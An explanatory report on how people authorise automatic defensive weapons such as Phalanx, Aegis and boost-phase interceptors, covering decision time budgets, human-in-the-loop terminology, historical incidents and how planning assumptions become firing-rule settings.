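# Human authorisation of pre-planned autonomous defensive responses in military systems

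## What a pre-authorised defensive response is

A pre-authorised response is a defensive action that people permit in advance and a system carries out when the conditions they set are met. The action may be to fire, jam or counterattack. Armed forces rely on such responses when an attack leaves too few seconds for a person to decide, and warships have carried guns capable of them since 1980.

The American destroyer Gravely used one such gun against an anti-ship cruise missile on 30 January 2024. Houthi fighters launched the missile towards the Red Sea at about 11:30 p.m. Yemeni time, and the ship shot it down, according to CENTCOM (2024), the US command for the Middle East. In Navy Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024), an unnamed defence official confirmed that the missile came that close and that the ship stopped it with its Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre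 gun that fires up to 4,500 rounds a minute.

Phalanx has two main modes, which the U.S. Navy's *Fire Controlman, Volume 2* (2000), a training course for sailors, sets out. In manual mode the computer identifies a threat and recommends firing, and an operator fires. In automatic mode the program picks out the threat, fires on it and checks whether the target is dead. Neither CENTCOM nor Navy Times gives the mode that Gravely's crew was using. Suppose it was automatic. Then nobody approved the shot, though it still depended on at least five earlier human decisions:

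1. Engineers designed the gun, its radar and the program that sorts threats from everything else in the sky. Design work goes on after a ship sails: the US Navy and Lockheed Martin wrote and fielded software updates for destroyers already under Houthi attack, as Eckstein (2024), in *US Navy making Aegis updates, training changes based on Houthi attacks*, reported.
2. Officers and engineers fixed the firing rules, meaning the conditions, in orders or in software, under which the system may engage a target.
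3. Military authorities issued rules of engagement, the directives stating when, where and how armed forces may use force. These bind the crew as well as the gun, and they cover much that no gun does, such as warning an approaching aircraft by radio.
4. Political decision-makers (elected or appointed civilian leaders with authority over the use of force) gave permission for the mission and for the force it might need.
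5. Someone on the ship ordered the gun into automatic mode.

A crew can have the first four and lack the fifth. Permission to shoot and an armed gun are separate, and different people supply them. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the American frigate Stark with two Exocet missiles, killing 37 sailors. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* quotes the Navy's investigators, who found that the rules of engagement were sufficient for the ship to defend itself "without absorbing the first hit". The crew put the Phalanx gun on standby about a minute before that hit, but nobody had put it on automatic. The captain said afterwards, in the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*, that the crew was still making the switch. Automatic mode might not have saved the ship, since the missiles came in near the edge of the gun's field of fire.

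The fifth decision can also go wrong in the other direction. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a British destroyer saw smoke ashore and warned nearby ships of a likely Iraqi missile. The smoke came from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up. The battleship Missouri launched chaff, a radar-reflecting material, as a decoy. The frigate Jarrett had already set its Phalanx gun to engage automatically, and the gun locked on to the chaff, fired, and hit Missouri with 20-millimetre rounds, as The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* recounts. Whoever set the gun to automatic had permitted it to shoot at missiles, but it fired at chaff that looked enough like one.

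### The systems

Phalanx is the best-known of the close-in guns, which protect a single ship at very short range after all other defences have failed. It searches for, detects, evaluates, tracks and engages targets, and assesses whether it has destroyed them, without outside help, according to the U.S. Navy's public fact file *MK 15* (2021). The Navy built it for "automated responses that exceed human reaction times" (Kunstmann, *Close-in Weapons Systems*, 2025) and later adapted it to defend bases on land against rockets and mortar shells.

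Aegis works at much longer range. It connects a warship's radar to fire-control software that can launch interceptor missiles (Osborn, *Ocean Warrior Defenses*). Bahtic (2026) reports in *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East* that one Aegis destroyer, USS Spruance, destroyed twelve drones and four anti-ship cruise missiles on a single deployment. Patriot does a similar job on land, using mobile radars and launchers to defend an area against aircraft and missiles. Active protection systems defend a single vehicle. Sensors on a tank detect an incoming rocket, and a launcher on the same tank destroys it a short distance away.

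Automated cyber defence uses software rather than munitions to block traffic, cut an infected machine off from the network or, in more aggressive versions, act against the attacker's own computers. It does not fit easily with the other kinds of response in law and policy. As the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes, the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not apply to cyber capabilities.

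These weapons are common. *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2021) describes twenty-eight air-defence systems that at least sixty states have operated. Watts and Bode relied on public material, including manufacturers' advertising, and they warn that outsiders do not know the rules of engagement that crews follow. The catalogue is therefore decent evidence of the systems' capabilities but weak evidence of what crews allow them to do.

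### Fixed rules and learned components

Many of these systems need no machine learning. People set limits on, for example, range, speed and heading, and the program compares each radar track with them. Even ranking targets does not require a learned model. Development of the Dutch Goalkeeper gun began in 1975, and Watts and Bode cite a claim by its manufacturer, Thales, that it handles the whole sequence automatically, "including selection of the next priority target".

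A learned component is software whose behaviour comes from training examples instead of written limits. It can help classify an object as a drone, a bird or an airliner, prioritise objects when many arrive together, and assign weapons to targets when interceptors are scarce. Learned components are attractive because nobody can write a good rule for every cluttered scene.

Learned models make it harder for people to judge what they are authorising. An officer can read a speed threshold and object to it, but no one can inspect a trained classifier that way, so whoever approves one has to rely on test results. If the firing rule says "engage missiles" and a learned model applies the label "missile", each round of training can change what the system fires at while the wording of the rule stays the same. US policy addresses this in part by requiring systems covered by Directive 3000.09 to go through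 testing and evaluation again if machine learning changes them, according to the Congressional Research Service.

A 2026 article in War on the Rocks, a defence journal, argues that AI differs from earlier automation because it reaches the verdict itself, faster than anyone can question it. The article acknowledges that automated air defences already complete engagements without human intervention, but only in a narrow range of cases and within limits that a person set beforehand. Its main example is the offensive use of the Maven Smart System to generate and prioritise targets in the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, so the argument applies to defensive systems only as far as they adopt the same kind of software.

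### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe how much control a person has over a system's engagements. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement. With a human on the loop, a person can stop an engagement but need not approve it. With a human out of the loop, a person can neither approve nor stop an engagement.

American policy classifies weapons slightly differently, by who selects the target. According to the Congressional Research Service, "in the loop" weapons engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, while "out of the loop" weapons select and engage targets on their own after activation. An intermediate category covers weapons whose operators can monitor and halt an engagement.

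In manual mode, Phalanx has a human in the loop. In automatic mode an operator can override it, so the human is at least formally on the loop. How useful the override is depends on the time budget, which is the seconds between first detection and the last moment at which a response can still work. It also depends on how much of that budget is a veto window, in which a supervisor can still stop the engagement. Watts and Bode describe the operator of Crotale NG, a French ground-based missile system, as "on the loop" only through a time-restricted veto.

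David Whetham and Kenneth Payne, two scholars of war writing on the blog Defence in Depth, challenge what was then the official British position, that a person would always be in or at least on the loop for life-or-death decisions. They argue that many integrated defences would be too slow to work if a person monitored them and intervened. If they are right, whether a human is in, on or out of the loop depends more on the situation and the time available than on the machine. The same gun, with the same override button, has a human on the loop against a slow drone and quite possibly out of the loop against a fast missile.

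The loop vocabulary also helps to distinguish a pre-authorised response from a fire-and-forget missile, which steers itself to its target after launch. A human has already chosen that target, so American policy classes such missiles as semi-autonomous, and an article in War on the Rocks treats them as carrying out a human decision.

A scripted attack differs from a pre-authorised defensive response because a person chooses when to start it and people have picked the targets, although planners may write out every step beforehand and software may run the whole sequence. Bahtic reports that USS Spruance launched dozens of Tomahawk cruise missiles at Iranian military targets between February and August 2026. In attacks of that kind, someone on the American side chooses the target and the time. The ship also shot down drones and missiles, but the other side determined when it had to respond to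 them.

In a pre-authorised response, the attacker, or whatever the sensors register as an attacker, determines when the system fires and at what. The people who gave permission approved only a description of what the system may shoot, and Jarrett's gun fired on something that fitted that description.

### Planning and release

Armed forces have traditionally separated planning the use of force from deciding to use it. A planner here is any officer, official, lawyer or engineer who helps to write the plan, the firing rules or the system settings. Planners rely on planning assumptions, which are claims about the threat, the surroundings or their own forces that they treat as true because they cannot yet confirm them. Release is the decision to let a particular use of force go ahead, and the person or office entitled to make that decision holds release authority.

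NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) describes how staffs write advance plans for threats that have not yet occurred and revise them periodically. Where staffs lack knowledge, they may make an assumption if it is logical, realistic and necessary for planning to continue. They may not assume away a serious problem, for instance by supposing that the enemy lacks some capability. They check each assumption as a possible source of risk, and if one turns out to be false, they have to plan an alternative course, which NATO calls a branch.

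None of this authorises anyone to carry out the plan. NATO treats approving a plan and authorising its execution as separate matters, even for supporting plans on subjects such as logistics. The North Atlantic Council, where NATO's member governments take decisions, issues separate initiating directives and execution directives.

American practice has followed the same division. The 2017 edition of *Joint Planning*, since superseded, called on regional and functional commands to give the Secretary of Defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff multiple feasible options to choose between. Civilian and military leaders discuss planning assumptions together in repeated reviews before that choice, according to The Lightning Press' *Adaptive Planning and Execution (APEX)*, a commercial summary of US doctrine and so a weaker source. The doctrine treats questioning an assumption and releasing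 force as separate acts, though the same political leader may do both, months apart.

Waiting until June lets somebody look at the facts of the day. Whetham and Payne, on Defence in Depth, give an example from the Falklands War of 1982. An aircraft approached the British fleet on an intercept course with an apparently hostile profile. Admiral Woodward had permission to shoot it down, both under his rules of engagement and in law, but he held fire. It was a Brazilian airliner flying from Durban to Rio de Janeiro. Whetham and Payne doubt that anyone knows how to build a system that would keep checking after all the criteria it had been given were satisfied.

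In British targeting doctrine, according to an article in War on the Rocks, a legal adviser considers whether the force could lawfully strike, and a policy adviser answers whether it should. Planners can write rules beforehand that settle much of the legal question. The policy question depends on the circumstances, and Woodward answered it when the aircraft was already on its way.

An automatic defence leaves nobody in Woodward's position, because a gun in automatic mode applies its firing rules and shoots. In pre-delegation, a senior authority grants its release authority to a subordinate before the event and under stated conditions, but the subordinate can still look at the target and hold fire.

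Pre-authorised defensive responses raise two questions. The first is how responsibility is divided among the planners who described the target, the political decision-makers who permitted force against anything that fits the description, and the officer who switched the system on. The second is whether planning and release remain separate when no human acts between detection and response.

One can reasonably argue that an officer who orders automatic mode has released force, because the officer makes a real decision on the day, knowing roughly what the threat is and which friendly ships and civilian aircraft are nearby. The case against is that the officer releases force against a category of target and never sees the particular one, so the planners who wrote the firing rules have in effect made the decision that a person like Woodward used to make. Neither answer looks right for every system.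 A captain who switches a gun to automatic for ten minutes with a clear view of the surrounding sky has released force in something close to the old sense, but it is much harder to say that of a defence that someone switched on last month and left running.

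## How much time there is to decide

People can make decisions during an engagement only if it lasts longer than the time the radar and the interceptor require. The number of seconds left over depends mostly on distance and speed, and can be roughly estimated with simple arithmetic.

### The time budget, step by step

Grigoraș and Mușat, in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into C-UAS Systems to Match the Modern Warfare Advancements*, divide defence against drones into detecting, identifying, deciding and defeating. Defence against missiles follows the same order, though tracking should be counted as a separate step because it takes time of its own.

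Against a missile that skims the sea, the curve of the Earth limits how early a ship's radar can detect it. OneSDR's *Radio Horizon Calculator*, a small reference site, gives the standard formula for that distance, the radar horizon:

d = 4.12(√h1 + √h2)

Here d is in kilometres, and h1 and h2 are the heights of the radar and the missile in metres. In a vacuum the multiplier would be 3.57, but the atmosphere bends radio waves slightly downwards, so the radar reaches a little beyond the straight-line horizon. The formula gives a best case, because conditions in the air just above the sea can hide a small missile for some distance after it comes over the horizon.

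A single radar return shows only that something is there, so tracking requires several returns to work out the object's speed and heading. Identification establishes whether the object is hostile, either electronically, for instance with a signal that friendly aircraft answer, or by checking its position and timing against known flight plans. Grigoraș and Mușat divide the decision into whether to engage, which depends on the rules of engagement, the political climate and the tactical situation, and which weapon to use. The interceptor's flight to the missile also takes up part of the available time.

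If the interceptor meets the missile at distance r from the ship, the time left for identifying and deciding is:

time left = (d − r)/v − tracking time − r/u

where v is the missile's speed and u is the interceptor's.

In a hypothetical example, a ship's radar stands 20 metres above the water and a missile flies 5 metres above it, so the radar horizon is 4.12 × (√20 + √5), or about 27.6 km. The crew wants to hit the missile at least 5 km away. Tracking takes 8 seconds, and an interceptor flying at 900 metres per second needs 5.6 seconds to travel that far.

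A missile at 300 metres per second, a little under the speed of sound, takes about 75 seconds to fly from the horizon to the 5 km line. Tracking and the interceptor's flight take up about 13 of those seconds, which leaves about 62 to decide. A missile at 900 metres per second covers the same distance in about 25 seconds, which leaves about 12. Tripling the missile's speed cuts the time to decide by a factor of about five, because tracking and the interceptor's flight still take 13 seconds.

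If eight of the fast missiles arrive together and one operator has to approve each shot, the operator has about 1.5 seconds per missile instead of 12. This is a simplification, since missiles seldom arrive at exactly the same moment and an operator can approve several shots at once. But an operator who approves all eight shots at once does so without checking each missile, which is close to automatic mode.

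Grigoraș and Mușat describe this problem in current counter-drone systems, where operators examine every radar track and activate each weapon by hand while the rest of a swarm gets through. They argue this without giving any timings. They propose that a person confirm what is hostile and the system then choose the weapon and fire. This moves the human decision earlier in the sequence, which helps only if identification is quick enough to leave the system time to respond.

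At very short range, there is no time for a human to decide. A rocket-propelled grenade fired from 50 metres away at 300 metres per second arrives in about 0.17 seconds, and a tank's active protection system has to complete its entire response within that time.

Official figures for real engagements are scarce, but one is close to the fast case in the illustration. In early 2024 Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, then deputy commander of CENTCOM, told CBS that a Houthi anti-ship ballistic missile takes about 75 seconds from launch to impact, and that a destroyer captain has "about 9 to 15 seconds" to decide whether to shoot it down. The quotation comes from The Palestine Chronicle's report on the broadcast. CBS News' own article, *U.S. Navy three-star admiral discusses the mission*, says only that crews often have seconds to decide whether to engage and with what.

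In Rev's transcript, *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks*, Cooper puts the missile's speed at about 3,000 miles an hour. At that speed it would cover roughly 100 km in 75 seconds, so he was probably describing a ship fairly close to the launcher. The missile climbs high above the horizon, which makes it easier to detect early than a sea-skimming missile, but the captain still has at most a fifth of the flight time to decide.

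### Reaction, judgement and consultation

People who argue about whether there is "time for a human" often have different human acts in mind. The quickest is a simple reaction, such as pressing a button when an expected light comes on. Psychologists usually put it at about a quarter of a second, which is still too slow for the grenade. That figure covers only the time to carry out a choice already made, not the time to make one.

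An operator needs much longer to make an informed judgement. ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, a policy article by Jacqueline Viteznik, describes situational awareness as three layers that build on each other: noticing what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. Viteznik draws on studies of drivers who take back control from a self-driving car. Drivers with less than about three seconds could not build even minimal awareness. Their awareness kept improving until about seven seconds, after which extra time helped less. Based on these findings, she proposes a minimum of five seconds before most lethal engagements, with exceptions for defences against incoming munitions.

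The driving evidence probably understates how long a weapon operator needs. Viteznik does not name the studies, and she chose driving because research on weapon operators is limited. A driver who looks up sees a familiar road and can recognise the cars on it. A radar operator sees symbols for objects many kilometres away, any of which might be an airliner, and the hardest part of the job may be doubting the symbol. Three seconds is therefore better read as the minimum time to notice something than as enough time to judge it. Cooper's figure of 9 to 15 seconds is more useful, though it is the time captains get rather than the time they need.

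*Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)* (Jones, Kress and colleagues, 2020), a student project at the US Naval Postgraduate School, examines keeping the risky steps of an engagement under human control. It splits an engagement into 17 steps, from collecting data to authorising a second attack, and sets time budgets for three threats. The budget is 58.7 minutes for a Chinese WZ-8 drone that an early-warning radar detects far away, and 9.72 minutes for a DF-21D ballistic missile. For a DF-17 hypersonic missile that a ship's Aegis radar detects, it is 1.5 minutes, which averages about five seconds a step.

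Jones and colleagues then rated each step for risk and automated the safe ones. They left a person to choose at the two most dangerous steps, which were checking how close friendly forces were and selecting the form of attack. With those settings, the defence could not respond within the 9.72 minutes. They concluded that commanders would probably have to tolerate more risk and automate more steps.

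Their result depends heavily on assumptions. They divided the time equally among the steps without measuring how long operators take, and they simulated a single missile on a straight course, assuming it would be detected and destroyed. They also dropped two short-range Army radars from the analysis because those left well under a minute. The project therefore cannot show how long a person needs, but it does show that in any real system, reserving time for careful human choice at one step leaves less for the others.

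Consulting political leaders takes even longer. Laboratory tests are little help in estimating how long, so the estimate has to be based on the steps involved. An officer has to recognise that the question is political, reach the leader or a deputy over a secure line, describe the situation to someone who has not been following it, answer questions, and pass the decision back down. Even a quick consultation would take a few minutes. A cabinet or an alliance would need longer because several people have to agree.

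The table compares these human limits with the cases above. The last row covers the part of an intercontinental missile's flight when its warhead coasts through space. Its figures come from *The Golden Dome Proposal* (Lamb, 2026), a seminar by the physicist who chaired a recent study of missile defence.

| Case | Time available | Simple reaction | Operator's judgement | Political consultation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
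| Grenade from 50 m | 0.17 s in total | No | No | No |
| Eight fast missiles, one operator | 1.5 s each | Yes | No | No |
| One fast missile | 12 s | Yes | Barely | No |
| One slow missile | 62 s | Yes | Yes | No |
| Warhead coasting through space | Part of 20–30 min | Yes | Yes | Possibly |

As the time to decide shrinks, political authorisation becomes impossible well before an operator's decision does. Against the slow missile, a captain has a full minute, which is enough to check a track and perhaps send it a radio warning, but not enough for a minister to be told that a decision is needed. Cooper's interview fits this pattern. He treated shooting down incoming missiles as self-defence for the crews to carry out. When the subject turned to Iranian advisers working with the Houthis in Yemen, he said that any action to weaken them would be "a policy decision".

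If there is no time to ask a president, somebody closer to the radar needs the authority to fire, which justifies pre-delegating it to a captain. Automatic mode removes the captain's decision as well, so it needs a separate justification, that the captain or the operator would also be too slow. This is true for the grenade and the eight fast missiles but doubtful for a single slow one.

### Missiles in their boost phase

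Politics and time conflict most sharply in boost-phase defence, which means hitting an intercontinental missile while its engines still burn. A successful hit stops the missile before it releases any warheads, so one system could in principle protect a very large area. Lamb puts the length of the boost phase at about three minutes.

Studies of boost-phase missile defence have long been discouraging. In 2003 the American Physical Society, the professional body for American physicists, found it virtually impossible in all but a few limited circumstances (Physics Today, *APS Study Points to Severe Limits on Boost-Phase Missile Defense*, 2003). Current US policy is nevertheless to pursue it. A January 2025 executive order called for space-based interceptors able to hit missiles in the boost phase, under the programme now named Golden Dome. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the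 Golden Dome*, consider the programme expensive and easy to circumvent.

The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) sets out the timeline for two North Korean missiles, the liquid-fuel Hwasong-15 and the solid-fuel Hwasong-18, which North Korea first tested in 2023. The Hwasong-18 finishes burning its fuel much sooner. All times in the table are measured from launch, except the flight time in the fifth row.

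| | Hwasong-15 | Hwasong-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Engines stop | 289 s | about 170 s |
| Sensors detect the launch | 45 s | 30 s |
| Defence can calculate where to aim | 65 s | 45 s |
| Latest interception that protects the whole continental US | about 260 s | 145 s |
| Time for the interceptor's flight, if it leaves at once | 195 s | 100 s |
| Decision time assumed | none | none |

The interceptors need all of that flight time because they must launch from a safe distance, typically 500 km or more from the point of interception. A fast interceptor stationed in a strip of sea off North Korea's east coast could reach a Hwasong-15 just in time. No safe position at sea or in the air is close enough to stop a Hwasong-18 launched towards Boston from the north of the country, even if the interceptor launches as soon as the defence knows where to aim, with no time spent deciding.

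Interceptors in orbit avoid the problem of where to wait, but the number needed depends on how much time is allowed for a decision. According to the American Physical Society, with no decision time, at least 400 would have to circle the Earth to keep one within reach of a single Hwasong-15. Allowing 30 seconds to decide raises that to 500. For a single Hwasong-18, the same 30 seconds raises the number from 1,600 to 3,600. Each interceptor covers a circle whose size depends on how long it can fly, so losing 30 seconds of a short flight shrinks the circle a great deal and many more interceptors are needed.

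For ten Hwasong-15 missiles launched in quick succession, the 30 seconds raise the number of interceptors needed from 4,000 to 5,500. At the study's prices, the extra 1,500 would cost very roughly $30 billion to $50 billion. Launches have become far cheaper since the National Academies set those prices in 2012, and the American Physical Society accepts that costs could fall by a factor of ten or more. Its estimates for orbiting interceptors favour the defence, since they leave out Alaska and the northern parts of the country, where protection would require intercepting missiles some 10 to 25 seconds sooner.

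The 30 seconds would be spent on technical checks and would include no consultation with a president. The American Physical Society defines decision time as time to check whether the launch is an intercontinental missile, another type of missile or a trick, to settle doubts about how the defence is performing, and to refine the estimate of where the missile is going.

Yet a president would have good reason to want a say. To hit a North Korean missile on its way to the United States, interceptors would usually have to reach it over China, and any that missed would come down in China or Russia. The American Physical Society warns that firing such a system by mistake could have very serious consequences, so it would have to distinguish a threatening launch from other events with very high confidence. The response that most needs political permission and certainty is therefore also one of those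 with the least time for either, and political leaders can have a say over it only before the launch.

### What buys time and what does not

Earlier detection adds the most time. In the illustration, doubling the height of the ship's radar from 20 to 40 metres extends its horizon to about 35 km and gives the crew 8.5 more seconds against the fast missile. A radar in an aircraft at 3,000 metres has a horizon of about 235 km. If it were powerful enough to detect the missile at that distance and could pass the track to the ship, the crew would have about four minutes against the fast missile and more than twelve against the slow one. With that much time, it might be possible to call a minister.

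More warning helps only if the information is good. Viteznik cites research in which delays of about ten seconds in position updates made it significantly harder for troops to tell friend from enemy. The American Physical Society thinks better sensors and machine learning might save some time in estimating a missile's path for boost-phase defence, but says nobody has worked out how much.

Layered defence, in which several weapons cover different ranges, gives commanders more time to decide. A captain can wait a few more seconds before firing long-range missiles if the ship has a Phalanx gun as a last resort. Leaders facing intercontinental missiles have a chance to decide during the 20 to 30 minutes of coasting flight, but not during the three-minute boost phase.

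But the layers are not independent, because debris from a boost-phase hit can confuse the sensors that must later find a surviving warhead. The American Physical Society also judges that the drawbacks of the current US system for the coasting phase outweigh its potential benefits.

Deliberation also takes time away from the outer layer of defence. In the illustration's fast-missile case, if the ship fires as soon as tracking ends, its interceptor meets the missile at about 10 km. If that one misses, a second interceptor launched immediately meets the missile at about 5 km. If the crew uses its 12 seconds to decide, there is time for only one shot. Losing the second shot is perhaps the strongest practical reason to use automatic mode even when a person could, strictly speaking, decide in time.

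Interceptors that a crew can destroy or steer away in flight partly ease the time limit, because the crew can fire first and use the flight time to think. This adds only 5.6 seconds for the ship, but could add up to about three minutes against a Hwasong-15. Firing first also changes the default, so the shot goes ahead unless the crew stops it. Even after an abort, the ship has one interceptor fewer, and over China the debris still falls and the Chinese authorities have still watched an American weapon approach.

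Extra operators help when many missiles arrive at once, provided that somebody keeps them from all choosing the same one, but they don't add time to decide about a single fast missile. Faster computers and interceptors can add only a limited amount of time. Even if tracking were instantaneous and the interceptor infinitely fast, the crew facing the 900-metre-per-second missile would have only the 25 seconds it takes to fly from the horizon to the 5 km line. Moving the decision to a more senior person leaves less time, since that person is usually further from the screen.

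The attacker can also reduce the time the defender has to decide, by flying lower or faster, by using hills to hide from radar, or by using fuel that burns faster. North Korea first tested the Hwasong-15 in 2017, and within six years it had a missile that finished burning about two minutes sooner. The American Physical Society expects a constellation of orbiting interceptors to take a decade or more to design and build. Its designers would have to set the time allowed for a decision without knowing which missiles the system will face.

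## How planning assumptions become firing rules

Before an attack, somebody has to choose the settings for a ship's automatic defences, such as a minimum speed for targets and a maximum number of missiles to fire. Each setting depends on an assumption about the enemy or about who else is flying nearby. If the assumption is wrong and nobody checks the target before the weapon fires, the ship may shoot down an airliner or let a missile through.

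### From an intelligence estimate to a machine setting

Aegis ships store such numbers in doctrine statements. Each is an if-then rule. If a radar track meets every condition on a list, the system takes a particular action, either on its own or after an operator agrees. Officers draft the statements and the ship's captain approves them. "Doctrine" normally means general guidance on how to fight, but here it means rules that a computer carries out. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a US Navy specification for technical manuals, describes a function that lets people insert doctrine by hand to "adjust and select automated system reactions".

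The Navy does not publish the statements that its Aegis crews use, but *Integrated Ship Defense* (Prengaman, Wetzlar and Bailey, 2001) includes a sample for the Ship Self-Defense System, which does a similar job at short range on aircraft carriers and amphibious ships. The table shows the sample's main conditions for two weapons, a short-range missile and the Phalanx gun.

| Condition | Missile | Gun |
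|---|---|---|
| Identity | Unknown | Unknown |
| Failed friend-or-foe checks | 1 | 0 |
| Minimum speed | 500 knots | 500 knots |
| Closest approach to the ship | Operator may enter | Operator may enter |
| Altitude | Operator may enter | Operator may enter |
| Tactical response | Normal | Sensitive |
| Automation | Automatic | Automatic |
| Missiles authorised | 2 | Does not apply |

The 500-knot limit shows how an intelligence estimate becomes a setting. Analysts first describe the missiles that an enemy has and how they fly. *SSDS Mk 2 Combat System Integration* (Thomas, Bailey and colleagues, 2001) shows how this analysis leads to a series of requirements, and finally to specifications for each radar, weapon and program. Prengaman and colleagues counted roughly 100 missile variants in service, in development or in prospect, which is too many to write a rule for each. Officers therefore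 need a feature that most of the missiles share and that the ship can detect. Hyer argued in the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's technical journal that it makes no sense to base doctrine on target characteristics that a ship's systems cannot measure. Radar can measure an object's speed but not whether it intends to attack, which is what the crew would most like to know. The assumption that the enemy will attack with fast missiles is therefore written into the rule as a minimum speed of 500 knots.

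Some information is lost when planning assumptions are turned into firing rules. The slow missile in the earlier example flies at 300 metres per second, or about 583 knots, and meets the speed condition. A propeller-driven attack drone at roughly 100 knots does not, so a crew expecting drones would need another statement with a lower minimum speed, which would also admit helicopters and light aircraft. The original minimum does not reliably exclude airliners either, because they can exceed 500 knots over the ground with a strong tailwind. A ceiling of a few thousand feet would exclude an airliner at cruising height, but also a missile diving on the ship from above. Whoever sets the ceiling is guessing which of these is more likely to appear.

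The right assumption can change from day to day. The choice of missile doctrine depends on the environment, as do radar settings and where to station the ship, according to a passage quoted in an article on Aegis by CIMSEC, a maritime security website.

### Identity, place, time and number of shots

The word "Unknown" in the sample probably matters more than the speed limit, because it apparently allows the system to fire on a track that nobody has identified as hostile if the track meets the other conditions.

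Air-defence commanders make the same choice for whole areas by ordering a weapons control status. Under "weapons free", units may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at objects identified as hostile. Under "weapons hold", they may fire only in self-defence or on a formal order. An unidentified aircraft is therefore a permitted target under "free" but not under "tight". "Free" makes sense only if the commander assumes that few friendly or civilian aircraft are in the area. All three statuses allow self-defence, which is presumably why a last-ditch ship defence can accept unknown tracks as targets.

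Identification also depends on assumptions. The friend-or-foe check in the sample uses a coded military signal that airliners do not send, so failing it suggests only that the object is not an allied military aircraft with working equipment. According to Thomas and colleagues, the newer version of the system checks at least three times when time allows, spacing the attempts so that a friendly aircraft in a radio dead spot can answer a later one. The sample requires one failed check before the missile fires and none before the gun fires. Watts and Bode quote a Thales sales manager who, while promoting a camera, made the fair point that radar can show an operator only whether an object is following its flight plan.

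Commanders can also protect friendly traffic by assigning it a corridor, a strip of airspace where defences hold fire or require stronger evidence before firing. A corridor works if friendly pilots stay inside it and the enemy stays out. An airliner that strays loses its protection, and an enemy who learns the route can send a missile down it.

Limits on where and when a weapon can act reduce the chance that it encounters something unexpected. On the Ship Self-Defense System, operators assign each doctrine statement to a sector around the ship. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) describes similar limits on weapons that search for their own targets. These weapons compare what they detect with a library of approved targets, within a set area and for a set time. Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, writes that the Pentagon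 successfully tested one such weapon, LOCAAS, which searched for missile launchers, but then declined to field it. Officials feared that it would hit the wrong things, especially as the search area or mission length grew.

The sample statement has no time condition. Unless an order or another part of the system sets an expiry time, the statement stays in force until somebody turns it off, even if the traffic it was meant for changed weeks ago.

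The number of shots depends on how well the interceptors work and how many missiles arrive together. Prengaman and colleagues give the formulas. If one shot stops a missile with probability Pe, then M shots stop it with probability

Pdef = 1 − (1 − Pe)^M

and the chance of stopping all N missiles in a raid is Pdef^N. Suppose that two missiles arrive and each shot works 80% of the time. One shot at each missile stops both 64% of the time, two shots at each 92%, and three 98%. If each shot in fact works only 60% of the time, two shots at each missile stop both only about 71% of the time. The formula also assumes that the shots fail independently, although a trick that fools one interceptor will often fool an identical one. That is a reason to combine different kinds of weapon, as Prengaman and colleagues recommend.

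### Who drafts, tests and signs

Different people write different parts of this, and the next table shows in simplified form how the American military divides the work. Public documents cover the engineers and the captain better than the staffs between them, so the rows on corridors and time limits reflect general practice.

| Setting | Who drafts it | Who tests or reviews it | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|---|
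| Expected threats | Intelligence analysts, then engineers | Navy test teams | Officials buying the system |
| Speed and height limits | Ship's officers | Crew, in drills and simulations | Captain |
| Identification criteria | Command staff; engineers for the software | Legal advisers; test teams | Senior commander |
| Protected corridors | Airspace planners | Air-defence and aviation staffs | Air-defence commander |
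| Geographic boundary | Command staff, then ship's officers | Legal advisers | Senior commander, then captain |
| Time limit | Command staff or ship's officers | Legal advisers, if it is in the rules of engagement | Commander or captain |
| Number of shots | Engineers calculate, officers enter | Test teams | Captain |

The US Secretary of Defense approves the standing rules of engagement, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issues them. Commanders at every level then write rules for their own missions, which must comply with the law and with their superiors' rules. On a ship, the captain adds battle orders. The tactical action officer directs the ship's weapons on the captain's behalf, and *Battle Orders*, a set of teaching notes for US captains, tells captains to use these orders to settle how much freedom that officer has to release weapons. It also recommends pre-planned responses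 for getting weapons ready.

Lawyers review a weapon before the armed forces field it, and legal advisers review the rules of engagement. An adviser may well approve a rule that permits fire on fast, unidentified objects closing on the ship, but never see the figure of 500 knots. Prengaman and colleagues mention no legal review of individual settings.

The statement omits one of the most important numbers, the threshold for track quality. The ship's officers can choose between "Normal" and "Sensitive", which each stand for a fixed threshold in the software, but they cannot edit the thresholds. Track quality is a running estimate of how rarely a track as good as the current one turns out to be false, stored as the base-10 logarithm of the average number of hours between such false tracks. A kind of track that appears falsely once in 24 hours starts at 1.38, and the score rises with each further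 detection and falls with each miss.

Engineers at the Applied Physics Laboratory allowed one false alert to operators a day, one false quick-reaction engagement in x hours, one false automatic gun engagement in 10x hours and one false automatic missile engagement in 100x hours. The value of x is secret, but Thomas and colleagues say that the interval between false engagements has to be much longer than the expected life of the system. If "Sensitive" selects the quick-reaction threshold, as the design suggests, then choosing it for the missile raises the tolerated rate of false missile engagements a hundredfold. Prengaman and colleagues call the added risk slight, which is consistent with a hundredfold increase if the original rate was tiny.

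They also say that such rates have to reflect the "operational and political impact" of hitting the wrong target. Engineers therefore made a political estimate, and the Navy's ship-defence specialists generally accepted it. The account mentions no elected or appointed civilian.

These tolerances offer less protection than they seem to. Track quality measures whether an object is really there, so an airliner on a clear day would give an excellent track. Prengaman and colleagues recognise that firing on a friendly object is a separate and very serious error, but the quality score does nothing to prevent it, so the conditions on identity, speed, height and course have to.

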